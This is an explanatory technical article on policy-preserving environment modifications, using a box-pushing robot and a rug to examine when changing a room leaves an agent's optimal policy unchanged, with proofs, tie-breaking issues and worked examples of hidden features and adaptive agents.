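# Policy-preserving environment modifications: when changing a world leaves an agent's optimal policy unchanged

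## What does it mean for a change to the world to preserve a policy?

A policy-preserving modification is a change to an agent's surroundings that leaves the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, unchanged. The term comes from research on robots that do incidental damage while doing their tasks. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposed that people could often rearrange the room around such a robot instead of reprogramming it, and singled out the rearrangements that don't affect its policy.

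Their running example is a robot that has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The quickest path crosses a rug, which the box dirties. The robot's engineers gave it accurate information about everything that affects speed but overlooked the rug, so it has no reason to avoid dirtying it. If someone removes the rug or covers it with a protective sheet, the robot still takes the same path, and the rug stays clean.

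The robot here is the *actor*. The person with the sheet is the *designer*, who is usually the robot's user rather than the engineer who built it. The dirt is a *negative side effect*, an undesired effect of the actor's behaviour that its model of the task leaves out.

### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

A task like this is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the textbook version, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

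In the box-pushing task, a state consists of the robot's two coordinates on a 15 by 15 grid and whether it is pushing the box, which makes 450 states. Each action is a move that succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot slides to the right. Every action takes one unit of time, so the reward is −1 per action until the robot reaches the goal, and the fastest trip has the highest total reward.

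A policy, written π, gives an action for every one of the 450 states, including those that the robot never enters. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the robot can expect from there on:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

In words: the reward for the action that π gives in state s, plus the value of each possible next state s′ weighted by its probability T. (Chi and colleagues also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, which keeps the total finite in a task that never ends. The box-pushing task ends at the goal and can do without it.)

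The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. If the cell ahead has value −8 and the cell to the right has value −10, moving ahead is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−10) = −9.2. If the best alternative is worth −10.5, the robot should move ahead. It should still move ahead if both action values are doubled or both are lowered by 50, because the policy depends only on which action has the highest value.

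An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy in every state. Chi and colleagues note that at least one such policy always exists, and that it need not involve any randomness. There may be several. If the robot can go round a table equally fast on the left or the right, both choices are optimal, and what it does depends on how its software breaks ties.

### Features, and the gap between the world and the model

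The coordinates and the pushing entry are *features*. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe states of this sort as factored, meaning that a state is any assignment of values to several variables. The room itself has many more than three variables, including where the rug lies, whether a sheet covers it, and whether there is a vase near the wall.

A full description of the environment is different from the actor's model, which consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards from which the actor computes a policy. A single state of the model, such as "at column 4, row 7, pushing the box", stands for many states of the world, and in some of these there is a clean rug under the box. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard such gaps between model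 and world as inevitable, since no engineer can foresee every room in which a robot will work or what its owners will mind.

The designer chooses which features the model includes. In the same 2022 article, for experiments in which the robot learns from human feedback, the state has a fourth feature, the type of surface under the robot, so that the robot can associate the feedback with the surface. With only three features, the model omits the rug, which is why the robot damages it. The omission also makes the remedy simple. The policy is computed without any information about the rug, so covering the rug with a sheet cannot change the policy, provided that the sheet does not also make the box harder to push.

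### What the definition requires

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the term "environment shaping" for altering the surroundings to reduce side effects. They define a modification as policy-preserving if "the actor's policy is unaltered by environment shaping". They assume that the actor computes an optimal policy again after each change. If π is the policy it computes in the old environment and π′ is the one it computes in the new environment, the definition requires that π′(s) = π(s) in every state s.

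Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's property requires that an actor recomputing its policy after the change would choose the old one again. This is more demanding than keeping the old policy in place. A robot that runs a frozen policy keeps it whatever anybody does to the room, even if someone bricks up the door that the policy sends it through. Some recent robotics takes advantage of this. ReSET, the system in *Prepare Before You Act* (2025), has a robot rearrange the objects in front of it until they resemble an arrangement that its existing policy handles well, and only then runs that policy. The rearranging deliberately alters things on which the policy depends, to make the task easier.

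Covering a rug changes the world and leaves the reward for the task alone, but an older result in reinforcement learning concerns changes to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if we assign each state an arbitrary "potential" and add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the state entered minus the potential of the state left. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that these additions cancel along the way, so every policy gets the same constant from a given start. Because this method, called potential-based reward shaping, doesn't change the world, Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, can define policy-invariant shaping in general as a relation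 between two processes with the same transitions and the same optimal policies.

### Four things that a change may leave alone

"The robot did exactly what it did before" can mean more than one thing. A change can affect any of four things, which are the policy in every state, the behaviour from the start state, the reward that the actor earns on its task, and the effects on everything else. In the rug example, the first three stay the same and only the last changes, so it is easy to confuse them. Other changes to the same room affect some of them without affecting others. For simplicity, we assume that the robot never slips.

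| Change to the room | Policy in every state | Behaviour from the start | Reward on the task | Effects on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the rug with a sheet | Same | Same | Same | The rug stays clean |
| Slide the rug further along the robot's path | Same | Same | Same | The rug gets dirty in its new place |
| Put a cabinet in a part of the room that the robot never enters | Different in cells behind the cabinet | Same | Same | The rug gets dirty as before |
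| Resurface the whole floor so that every move takes twice as long | Same | Same | Lower | The rug gets dirty as before |
| Block the robot's usual corridor when another is equally short | Different | Different | Same | Depends on what lies in the other corridor |

"Behaviour from the start" covers the robot's choices in every state it can reach from its starting point while following its policy. The cabinet leaves those choices unchanged but alters others, because a robot standing behind it would now have to go round. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have no separate name for such a change, so we can call it a *route-preserving modification*. This property is weaker than theirs, and the difference begins to matter once somebody picks the robot up and puts it down behind the cabinet. If the robot also has a 10% chance of sliding back, it can reach cells well off its intended line, and a route-preserving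 cabinet has to stand clear of all of them.

A designer who watches the robot will usually learn only how it behaves from the start state. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's scheme, the actor supplies a number of sample trips from start to goal rather than its whole policy, because a compact description of a policy is hard to produce for a large problem. If these trips cover every state the robot can reach, the designer can reconstruct its choices in those states, but the trips provide no evidence about the cells behind the cabinet.

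Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that a policy-preserving change guarantees that the actor completes its task with a slack of zero. The *slack* is their limit on how much task performance the actor may lose because of the designer's changes. If the best trip in the original room was worth V and the actor's trip in the altered room is worth V′, then V − V′ must not exceed the slack. The resurfaced floor shows that preserving the policy is not enough to guarantee zero slack. The slower floor doubles all the totals, which leaves the ranking of actions in each cell and therefore the policy unchanged, but a trip that was worth −20 is now worth −40, a loss of 20. The guarantee does hold when the change also leaves the actor's rewards and transition probabilities as they were, as the sheet over the rug does.

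A change that preserves the policy does not necessarily reduce side effects. Sliding the rug along the path, for example, satisfies the definition but does not reduce them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore treat side effects separately. They call shaping *admissible* if the actor can still complete its task within the slack and the side effects do not get worse, and *robust* if the side effects stay within what the designer tolerates for every policy that the slack allows. Removing or covering the rug is robust because no route then brings the box into contact with it. Moving the rug to a corner off the robot's path also preserves the policy, but it prevents contact only as long as the path stays the same.

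A change may also have effects that nobody checked for. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that a permanent change can hamper the robot in later tasks or introduce new side effects, and that even a temporary one can get in the way of other agents in the same space. For example, a sheet that makes no difference to a robot pushing boxes may be a significant obstacle for a robot that vacuums.

### Why anyone would want the property

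The obvious alternative is to add a penalty for dirt on rugs to the robot's model, or forbid certain actions, and let the robot compute a better policy. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) takes this approach with teams of robots that together cause harm none of them causes alone. A monitor calculates the penalty for their joint policy, estimates each robot's share of the blame, and uses that share to derive a penalty function for the robot's own model. Each robot then computes a new policy.

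Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that extensively revising the model of a robot already working in somebody's house is likely to mean suspending the robot and evaluating it exhaustively before it returns to service, since the update may introduce new risks. The update also requires the original engineers' knowledge of the system, so a user without it has to send the robot back to the manufacturer. Sometimes no better policy exists. If the rug covers the entire floor, every route to the goal dirties it, and only changing the room can help.

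Covering the rug avoids all of this. The user doesn't need access to the robot's code or to know whether it can learn. The recomputed policy is identical in every state, so earlier test findings about the robot's choices still hold. Findings about the effects of those choices may not, because nobody has yet checked whether the sheet bunches up under the wheels. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein cite the example of Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to cut glare and repositioned air-conditioning units. This is evidence that operators will alter a workplace to improve their robots' performance, but not that the robots' policies stayed the same.

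Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also limit the case for shaping to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that a dangerous side effect can justify taking a system out of service to correct its reward.

The user can lay down the sheet without knowing anything about the robot's model. But to know beforehand that the robot will carry on as it did, the user has to know something about that model, at least whether it includes the rug. The 2022 article acknowledges that it is hard to determine in advance whether a modification is policy-preserving, because the answer depends on the agent's model.

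## How does the feature-partition argument work?

A sheet over the rug cannot change the robot's policy, because the robot computes that policy without any information about the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein generalize this observation in their Proposition 2, which states that the policy stays the same if the designer alters none of the features it depends on.

### Proposition 2 and its proof

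Let F be the set of all features of the environment, F_P the features on which the actor's policy depends, and F_D the features that the designer's modification alters. According to Proposition 2, a modification is certain to be policy-preserving if

F_D = F \ F_P

where the backslash means "without". Write f_P for the values of the features in F_P before the change and f′_P for their values afterwards. The proof is by contradiction:

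1. Take a modification for which F_D and F_P have no feature in common and together make up F. Suppose that it changes the policy all the same, so that π ≠ π′.
2. The actor always computes an optimal policy and always breaks ties in the same way. If its policy is different, the modification must therefore have altered at least one feature in F_P, so f_P ≠ f′_P.
3. But the modification alters only features in F_D, and none of those is in F_P. So f_P = f′_P, which contradicts step 2.
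4. The supposition in step 1 was therefore false, and π = π′.

Step 2 contains nearly all of the reasoning. If the policy depends only on F_P, some function g gives the robot's action for any values of those features. The same values always produce the same action, so for any given position of the robot, g(f_P) = g(f′_P). Written this way, the proof doesn't need a contradiction, and the result nearly restates what F_P means. The logic is sound, but a user can't use the proposition to find out whether a particular feature belongs to F_P.

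The condition in the proposition is also stricter than the proof requires. Taken literally, F_D = F \ F_P means that the modification alters *every* feature on which the policy does not depend. Covering the rug and leaving the vase alone would fail this condition, because the policy doesn't depend on the vase either. For a single modification, it is enough that F_D and F_P share no feature (F_D ∩ F_P = ∅), which is all that step 3 uses. The assumption that the two sets together make up F appears in step 1 and is not used again. Perhaps Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mean F_D to contain everything that the designer could alter with any of the available modifications.

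Even this weaker condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the speed of the floor belongs to F_P because a single slow patch could make the robot take a detour, but making the whole floor equally slow doesn't change the policy.

### Why the actor needs a fixed rule for ties

A robot that can go round a table equally fast on the left or the right faces what *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls an argmax tie. The features in F_P determine which policies are optimal, but not which of these the robot will follow.

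Now suppose there is a rug on the left and a vase on the right, and the robot's software breaks ties at random. The user sees the robot go left over the rug, then covers the rug with a sheet. The robot plans again, breaks the tie the other way, and knocks over the vase. The policy has changed although nobody altered a feature in F_P, so step 2 of the proof fails. The sheet didn't cause the change, since the robot might have switched sides even if nobody had touched the room.

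A fixed rule, such as taking the tied action that comes first in a numbered list, removes this problem. Different fixed rules can lead to different behaviour. In experiments in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that favoured low-numbered actions clearly preferred one of two optimal policies, and an agent that favoured high-numbered actions preferred the other. Either rule works for Proposition 2, as long as the actor uses the same one before and after the modification.

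A fixed tie-breaking rule isn't quite enough, though. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes an agent that breaks ties with a single numbered list of every outcome distribution that any policy could produce in any environment. Among the best policies, the agent chooses the one whose outcome distribution comes first on the list. If several policies produce that same distribution, it chooses the policy with the lowest number.

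Suppose the outcomes include the state of the rug, and "goal reached, rug clean" comes before "goal reached, rug dirty". With a bare rug on the left of the table, the robot goes right. Once the user has covered the rug, both routes end with a clean rug, so the rule falls back on the policies' numbers, and the robot may go left even though the rule hasn't changed. The proof needs a fixed rule that doesn't use any feature the designer alters. Taking the first action on a list meets both requirements, as long as nobody reorders the list.

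### A version with the conditions spelled out

To find out which features can be left out of F_P, we have to look at how the actor computes its policy. Write each state as a pair (p, d). In the box-pushing task, p contains the robot's coordinates and whether it is pushing the box, while d contains the features that the designer might alter, such as where the rug lies, whether a sheet covers it and how dirty it is. Suppose that d plays no part in any of the following:

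- the set of available actions, A(p)
- the reward for the task, r(p, a)
- the probabilities of the next p, written P(p′ | p, a)

Then the set of optimal actions in state (p, d) is the same for every d.

These conditions don't restrict what happens to d. Its next value may depend on the robot's position, on the action and on the old value of d:

P(p′, d′ | p, d, a) = P(p′ | p, a) · P(d′ | p, d, a, p′)

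The theorem has to allow for features that the robot can influence, because the rug gets dirty exactly when the robot pushes a box over it. Otherwise, the theorem would not cover side effects.

The proof uses value iteration, the method by which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's actor solves its decision process. The computation begins with a value of zero for every state, V₀(p, d) = 0, and then improves its estimates in rounds:

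Q_{k+1}(p, d, a) = r(p, a) + Σ P(p′, d′ | p, d, a) · V_k(p′, d′)

V_{k+1}(p, d) = the largest Q_{k+1}(p, d, a) among the actions in A(p)

The sum runs over all possible pairs (p′, d′). We can now show by induction that d never enters these estimates. It is absent from V₀, which is zero everywhere. Suppose that it is also absent from V_k, so that V_k(p′, d′) is simply V_k(p′). Then for each p′ we can add up the terms for all the possible values of d′ first. Their probabilities, given p′, sum to 1 whatever they are, and the equation becomes

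Q_{k+1}(p, d, a) = r(p, a) + Σ P(p′ | p, a) · V_k(p′)

The right-hand side does not depend on d. Maximizing over A(p) doesn't reintroduce d, so V_{k+1} doesn't depend on it either, and neither does the value function in any later round.

The argument also needs the rounds to lead to the true optimum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) gives standard conditions for tasks that end at a goal and use no discount factor. The task must have finitely many states and actions, and every step must have a positive cost. At least one policy must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that isn't must have an infinite expected cost. Value iteration then converges to a unique optimal value function.

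The box-pushing task meets these conditions if the robot can reach its goal from everywhere. The reward is −1 per step, so a robot with some chance of never arriving has an expected total reward of negative infinity. Since d doesn't appear in any round, it doesn't appear in the limit either. The optimal action values therefore don't depend on d, and neither does the set of actions with the highest value. If the actor breaks ties by a rule that ignores d, it chooses the same action for every d.

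Proposition 2 assumes we already know which features belong to F_P. The explicit version gives three things to check before leaving a feature out. It also covers changes in how d behaves, because the only fact the proof uses about the probabilities of d′ is that they sum to 1. The conclusion is the same whether we describe the sheet as a new value of a feature ("covered") or as a new rule for how the rug gets dirty.

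The closest published result to this argument is in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021). In one of its examples, an agent walks through a park and sees ducks on a pond through its camera. The paper proves that if the ducks affect neither the reward nor the agent's movements, at least one optimal policy ignores them. The proof works backwards from the last step of a fixed-length task and eliminates the ducks in the same way, by summing the probabilities of everything they might do next.

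Efroni and colleagues assume that the agent can't influence the ducks. That assumption would exclude a feature like dirt on a rug, but this step of their proof doesn't need it. They conclude only that at least one optimal policy ignores the ducks. If two paths are equally good, an agent that goes left when it sees ducks and right when it doesn't is also optimal. This is another reason the tie-breaking rule has to ignore d.

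The condition on the reward can be weaker for exogenous features, which the agent's actions do not influence. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) shows that if part of the reward depends only on such features and is added to the rest, the agent can ignore that part when it computes its policy. For example, a bonus for sunny weather would raise the value of the robot's states on some days, but it would raise the value of every action equally. The robot cannot ignore a penalty for dirt on the rug in the same way, because its actions determine whether it incurs the penalty.

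The argument also extends to several actors. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider groups, such as self-driving cars in a city, whose members have the same capabilities and the same kind of model but different starting points and goals. They state that a policy-preserving modification preserves every member's policy. Different starting points make no difference because the induction covers every state. For different goals, we can repeat the induction with each actor's reward, provided that none of these rewards depends on d. They also have to assume that the modification creates no new coordination problem between the actors.

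### A corridor with three cells

For example, a corridor might have a left cell, a middle cell and a goal cell. The robot is in the left cell with its box. It can move left or right, every move takes one unit of time, and no move fails. If it tries to move left from the left cell, it stays where it is. A bare rug may or may not lie in the middle cell. Here p is the robot's cell and d is whether the rug is there.

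Value iteration starts with the values 0, 0 and 0. After one round they are −1, −1 and 0, because the robot must make at least one move from either of the first two cells. After two rounds they are −2, −1 and 0, and further rounds don't change them.

In the left cell, moving right is worth −1 + (−1) = −2 and moving left is worth −1 + (−2) = −3. In the middle cell, moving right is worth −1 and moving left is worth −3. So the robot moves right twice. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set a penalty of 5 for pushing the box over the rug in their box-pushing experiments, and we can use the same penalty here.

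| Middle cell | Value of left cell | Value of middle cell | Value of goal | Side-effect penalty for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rug | −2 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| No rug | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The task values are the same in both rows because the calculation doesn't include the rug. If the engineers had included the penalty in the robot's reward, the left cell would be worth −7 with the rug and −2 without it. The robot would still go straight ahead, since the corridor has no other route to the goal. But if there were also a clean four-step detour, worth −4, removing the rug would change the optimal policy from taking the detour to going straight ahead.

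### The network diagram

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein illustrate the class of problems they consider with a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram that shows the features at one time step and at the next, with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Their network separates the task reward, r_P, from the penalty for side effects, r_N. The task reward depends on the features in F_P and the penalty on the features in F_D, so the designer can change the penalty without changing the task reward. In the corridor, r_P is −1 per move and r_N is the penalty of 5 or 0.

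The separation only has to hold in one direction. Whether the robot incurs the penalty in the corridor depends on where the box is as well as where the rug is, so r_N depends partly on a feature in F_P. This doesn't break the guarantee, and neither does the robot making the rug dirty as it moves. The guarantee does fail if d affects the task reward, the available actions or the next p, for example if the rug slows the robot down.

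### Admissible, proper and robust shaping

The induction also shows why the guarantee of zero slack holds for the sheet over the rug but not for the slower floor. Under the three conditions on d, neither the optimal values nor the optimal actions depend on d. In the corridor, the best trip is worth −2 before and after the user removes the rug, so the loss is zero.

Besides admissible and robust shaping, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define *proper* shaping, which is admissible and also brings the side-effect penalty within the designer's tolerance. Their corollary guarantees only that a policy-preserving modification gives admissible shaping if their algorithm selects it. The selection condition is needed because a modification can preserve the robot's policy and still make the damage worse, as when someone lays a second rug across its path.

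The algorithm alternates between the actor and the designer. The actor computes its policy for the current room and supplies sample trips, which the designer uses to estimate the penalty. If the penalty exceeds the tolerance, the designer picks the modification with the highest utility, which is the expected fall in the penalty minus the modification's cost. The actor then plans again, and if it can no longer reach the goal within the slack, the algorithm rejects the change. At the end, the algorithm returns the room with the lowest penalty it found. The original room is one of the candidates, so the result can't be worse than the original.

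When estimating the fall in the penalty, the designer assumes that the actor will keep its current policy. This assumption is correct for a policy-preserving modification, so the estimate's accuracy depends only on how well the designer knows the policy and the side effects. In the box-pushing experiments, the designer subtracts 0.4 per unit of area for removing a rug and 0.2 for covering it. If the rug in the corridor has an area of one unit, removing it has a utility of 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 and covering it has a utility of 4.8. The benefit of blocking the robot's way to a rug is harder to predict, because the robot will choose a new route and may do other damage there.

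The algorithm doesn't always achieve proper shaping. There may be no available modification that brings the penalty within the tolerance, or the only one that does may have a cost greater than the reduction in penalty. If removing the rug had a cost of 6 and no other modification helped, the algorithm would leave the rug in place, and the penalty would remain 5.

Robustness concerns what happens if the actor follows some other policy that the slack allows. Here too it helps that the task values don't involve d. The argument of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) relies on a similar fact about any given policy: if it ignores the irrelevant factors, they don't affect its action values. So when the designer alters only d, the same d-ignoring policies are within the slack before and after the change, and the designer has to check whether any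 of them now causes too much damage. (Taken literally, the definition of robustness also covers bricking up the corridor. No policy is then within the slack, so there is none that could violate the tolerance. It is sensible to require admissible shaping as well.)

In 2021, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein wrote that a policy-preserving modification gives robust shaping if Pr(F_D = f_D) = 0 for all combinations of feature values. They can't have meant this, because the rug in the corridor is either there or not, so the two probabilities must sum to 1 and cannot both be zero. In the 2022 journal version, Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the condition to combinations "that lead to NSE greater than δD", where NSE means negative side effects and δD is the designer's tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, only the bare rug in the middle cell must have probability zero, and removing the rug achieves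 this.

If the tolerance is above zero, the reworded condition has to refer to the total penalty for a trip. Suppose each cell of bare rug adds a penalty of 5 and the designer tolerates 6. No single position of the box exceeds the tolerance, but a trip across two such cells incurs a penalty of 10.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also write that a policy-preserving modification reduces side effects by enforcing Pr(F_D = f_D | f_P, π) = 0. In their example, there must be no rug on the robot's shortest path. They again write the equation for all combinations of values, though the example suggests that they mean the harmful ones. Unlike the probability in the robustness condition, this one is conditional on the policy π. Moving the rug to a corner off the path may therefore satisfy only the conditional version, while covering or removing it satisfies both.

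## Is it enough that the agent does not observe the feature?

It is not enough that the agent does not observe the feature. If a cover on the floor makes the box harder to push, a robot may do better on another route even though it can't detect the cover. The explicit version of the theorem excludes such a cover through its condition on the transition probabilities. Proposition 2 has no such condition, and whether it excludes the cover depends on what "the features on which the policy depends" means.

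### Two readings of F_P

Proposition 2 is false if F_P, the set of features the policy depends on, contains only the policy's inputs as a function from states to actions. The box-pushing robot's inputs are its two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box, so the proposition would let the user change anything else in the room.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiments contain a counterexample to the first reading of the proposition. The designer can choose from 24 possible modifications, such as covering the rug or moving the vase to a corner. All of them count as policy-preserving except blocking access to the area around the rug and the vase. Neither the rug nor the barrier is an input to the robot's policy, so the first reading would wrongly classify the barrier as policy-preserving too. The experiments also include a simulated car whose only input is its location. One modification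 lowers the speed limit, which removes the option of driving fast. The speed limit isn't an input either, but a car that used to drive fast can no longer follow its old policy.

F_P therefore has to contain everything used to compute the policy, including whatever determines the available actions, the task rewards and the transition probabilities. The proof then works, but the proposition is close to a restatement of its premise, because to show that the rug is not in F_P, the user has to show that it makes no difference to the computation.

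In the 2022 version, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe F_P as the features "affecting the actor's policy", which fits the second reading better. But both versions explain the rug example by saying that the actor's state representation may leave out the rug because it is not relevant to the task. Leaving the rug out only shows that it isn't an input. The guarantee depends on the rug being irrelevant to the task, and an engineer can leave out a relevant feature too.

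*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents the two kinds of dependence separately, using diagrams with one node for an agent's decision and another for the rule by which the agent makes it. An observation influences the decision directly, while the probabilities that govern the rest of the world can influence the choice of rule. The friction of a floor can therefore affect a robot's policy even if the robot never observes it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds the second kind of dependence into its definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

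### A cover that makes the floor slippery

Suppose the robot can reach its goal in 4 moves, all over a rug, or in 6 moves around it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the box where it is. (In the original experiments, a failed move slides the robot to the right, which would complicate the arithmetic.) A move that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average. The short route therefore takes an average of 4/0.9 = 4.44 steps and the long one 6/0.9 = 6.67, so the robot goes over the rug.

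The user now protects the rug with a plastic cover on which the robot's wheels slip, and the probability of success there falls to 0.5. The short route then takes an average of 4/0.5 = 8 steps, while the long one still takes 6.67. The best route has changed, although the robot has no sensor for covers and so receives the same inputs as before.

How much the cover matters depends on how slippery it is:

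| Success probability on the cover | Cost over the rug | Cost around the rug | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.44 | 6.67 | Over |
| 0.7 | 5.71 | 6.67 | Over |
| 0.6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Either |
| 0.5 | 8.00 | 6.67 | Around |

A moderately slippery cover alters the transition probabilities and makes every trip slower, but the robot should still go over the rug. Below 0.6, it should go around. Even then, the best action stays the same in some places. If the robot starts one move along the covered route, it should carry on, because the remaining three moves take 6 steps, while going back takes 2 steps and the long route another 6.67.

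*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction for hidden conditions, which it calls contexts. Contexts overlap if a single policy that ignores the context can perform well in all of them. They don't overlap if every memoryless policy that ignores the context does noticeably worse than it could in at least one. Contexts with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 overlap, because going over the rug is best in both. Contexts with 0.9 and 0.5 don't, because a robot that always goes over the rug wastes 1.33 steps per trip when the cover is slippery, and one that always goes around wastes 2.22 when it isn't.

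In one simulated task, mass and friction vary and the contexts still overlap, so hidden friction is often harmless. It changes the optimal policy when it makes some alternative better than the agent's current choice. The user can't tell whether this will happen without knowing the value of each alternative.

### The same cover and three kinds of agent

Whether the robot changes its route depends on how it gets its policy. If it plans from a fixed model in which every move succeeds with probability 0.9, it will calculate an average of 4.44 steps for the short route and 6.67 for the long one, however many times it replans. So its policy stays the same in every state, and the cover counts as policy-preserving under Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's definition. But the policy is no longer optimal in the actual room, where each trip now takes an average of 8 steps, 3.56 more than before the user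 laid the cover and 1.33 more than the long route would take.

This also undermines the slack check in their algorithm. A robot with a fixed model would still calculate a cost of 4.44, so the algorithm would accept the slippery cover even with a slack of zero. Recording the cover on the map shared by the actor and the designer would help only if the robot's software assigned a lower probability of success to "plastic cover".

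A second kind of robot re-estimates its model from experience. It can't see the cover, but it can record how often its moves fail. Suppose it has made 100 attempts on the bare rug, 90 of them successful, and gives all its data equal weight. After n attempts on the cover, half of them successful, its estimated success rate is (90 + 0.5n)/(100 + n). This falls below 0.6 once n exceeds 300, which takes about 38 trips. If the robot uses only its last 20 attempts, it will typically switch to the long route after about three trips. A user who watches the robot for an afternoon might therefore conclude that the cover preserves the policy, and find a week later that it doesn't.

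Agents of this kind are common in current research. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a context may be "implicitly observable" to an agent that has no explicit access to it, since the agent can estimate the dynamics from its history of observations. In *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), the environment draws a hidden context at the start of each episode, and the agent has to infer it through interaction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers hidden properties such as friction while the agent is acting, predicts which actions would be unsafe under them, and filters those actions out. A change in friction can therefore alter what the agent does even though the agent has no friction sensor.

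The system that Benad and colleagues built makes it harder to say what "the same policy" means. It compresses a sliding window of recent states, actions and resulting changes of state into eight numbers that adjust the agent's behaviour. The agent doesn't learn during testing, so its policy is fixed if "policy" means a rule that gives an action for every recent history. But if it means a rule that gives an action for every position, the policy can change within seconds of somebody laying a slippery cover. On test tasks that included hidden reversals of the controls, the system outperformed domain randomization, which trains one policy across many varied environments, by 58.1%. Much of the benefit presumably comes from reacting to conditions that the agent doesn't observe directly.

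The third kind of robot learns by trial and has no model. It stores an estimated value for each route and adjusts the estimate after each trip. Suppose it starts with the correct values, −4.44 and −6.67, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If every trip over the cover takes the average 8 steps, the estimate after n trips is −8 + 3.56 × 0.9ⁿ. On the tenth trip, this falls below the long route's value of −6.67, and the robot switches to the long route.

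Such a robot may also change its policy in one place and not in another. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses a test that relies on this difference between agents with and without a model. The experimenters change the reward in one small zone without telling the agent, which alters the best actions across the whole state space. An agent that uses its model well can apply the new information in places it hasn't visited recently. A robot that learns only by trial might avoid the slippery cover from its usual starting point but still head straight for it from the other side of the room.

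Taking the cover away doesn't necessarily restore the old policy either. Once the robot goes around the rug, it gets no new data about the rug, so its low estimate for the short route doesn't change. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a set of university exercises, reproduces a standard demonstration of this. An agent learns a model of a maze and uses it to find the best path. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter path. The ordinary agent never switches to it, but a version that gets a bonus for actions it hasn't tried for a long time does.

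Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that the designer tries out modifications and resets the environment if the result is unsatisfactory. This is harmless with their actor because it plans from the current map. But a robot that learns from experience can still have a different policy after the designer resets the environment.

### Two doors and a change in the odds

An agent can also know that a feature matters but be unable to observe it. Suppose the robot's goal lies behind a wall with two doors, one of which is always locked. The robot can't tell which until it tries a door. The trip takes 4 steps if the first door it tries is open, and 10 if it has to walk to the other door.

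The robot can't observe which door is locked, but it knows that the locked door is the left one 30% of the time and the right one 70% of the time. Trying the left door first takes 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 steps on average, and trying the right door first takes 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, so the robot goes left. If the caretaker changes the routine so that the left door is locked 70% of the time and the right door 30%, the two averages swap and the robot should go right, even though it still can't observe which door is locked.

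Changing the hidden feature's value is different from changing its probabilities. If someone locks the left door today as a one-off, the robot will still try it first and take 10 steps. Its policy stays the same and only the result is worse. A change in the caretaker's routine alters the probabilities and, with them, the best policy. A robot that learns of this change will behave differently, while one that doesn't will keep trying the left door first and take 8.2 steps on average.

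The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world, and the policy maps belief states to actions. The reward for an action is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

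ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s and R(s, a) is the reward for action a in that state. The formula depends on the probabilities of the unobserved state but not on its actual value.

If we define the policy in the two-door example as a function of the belief state, it is the same under either routine. The robot tries the left door first if the right one is more likely to be locked. But this definition makes the odds an input to the policy, and therefore part of F_P. Under either description, the robot's inability to see which door is locked doesn't guarantee that it will behave as before.

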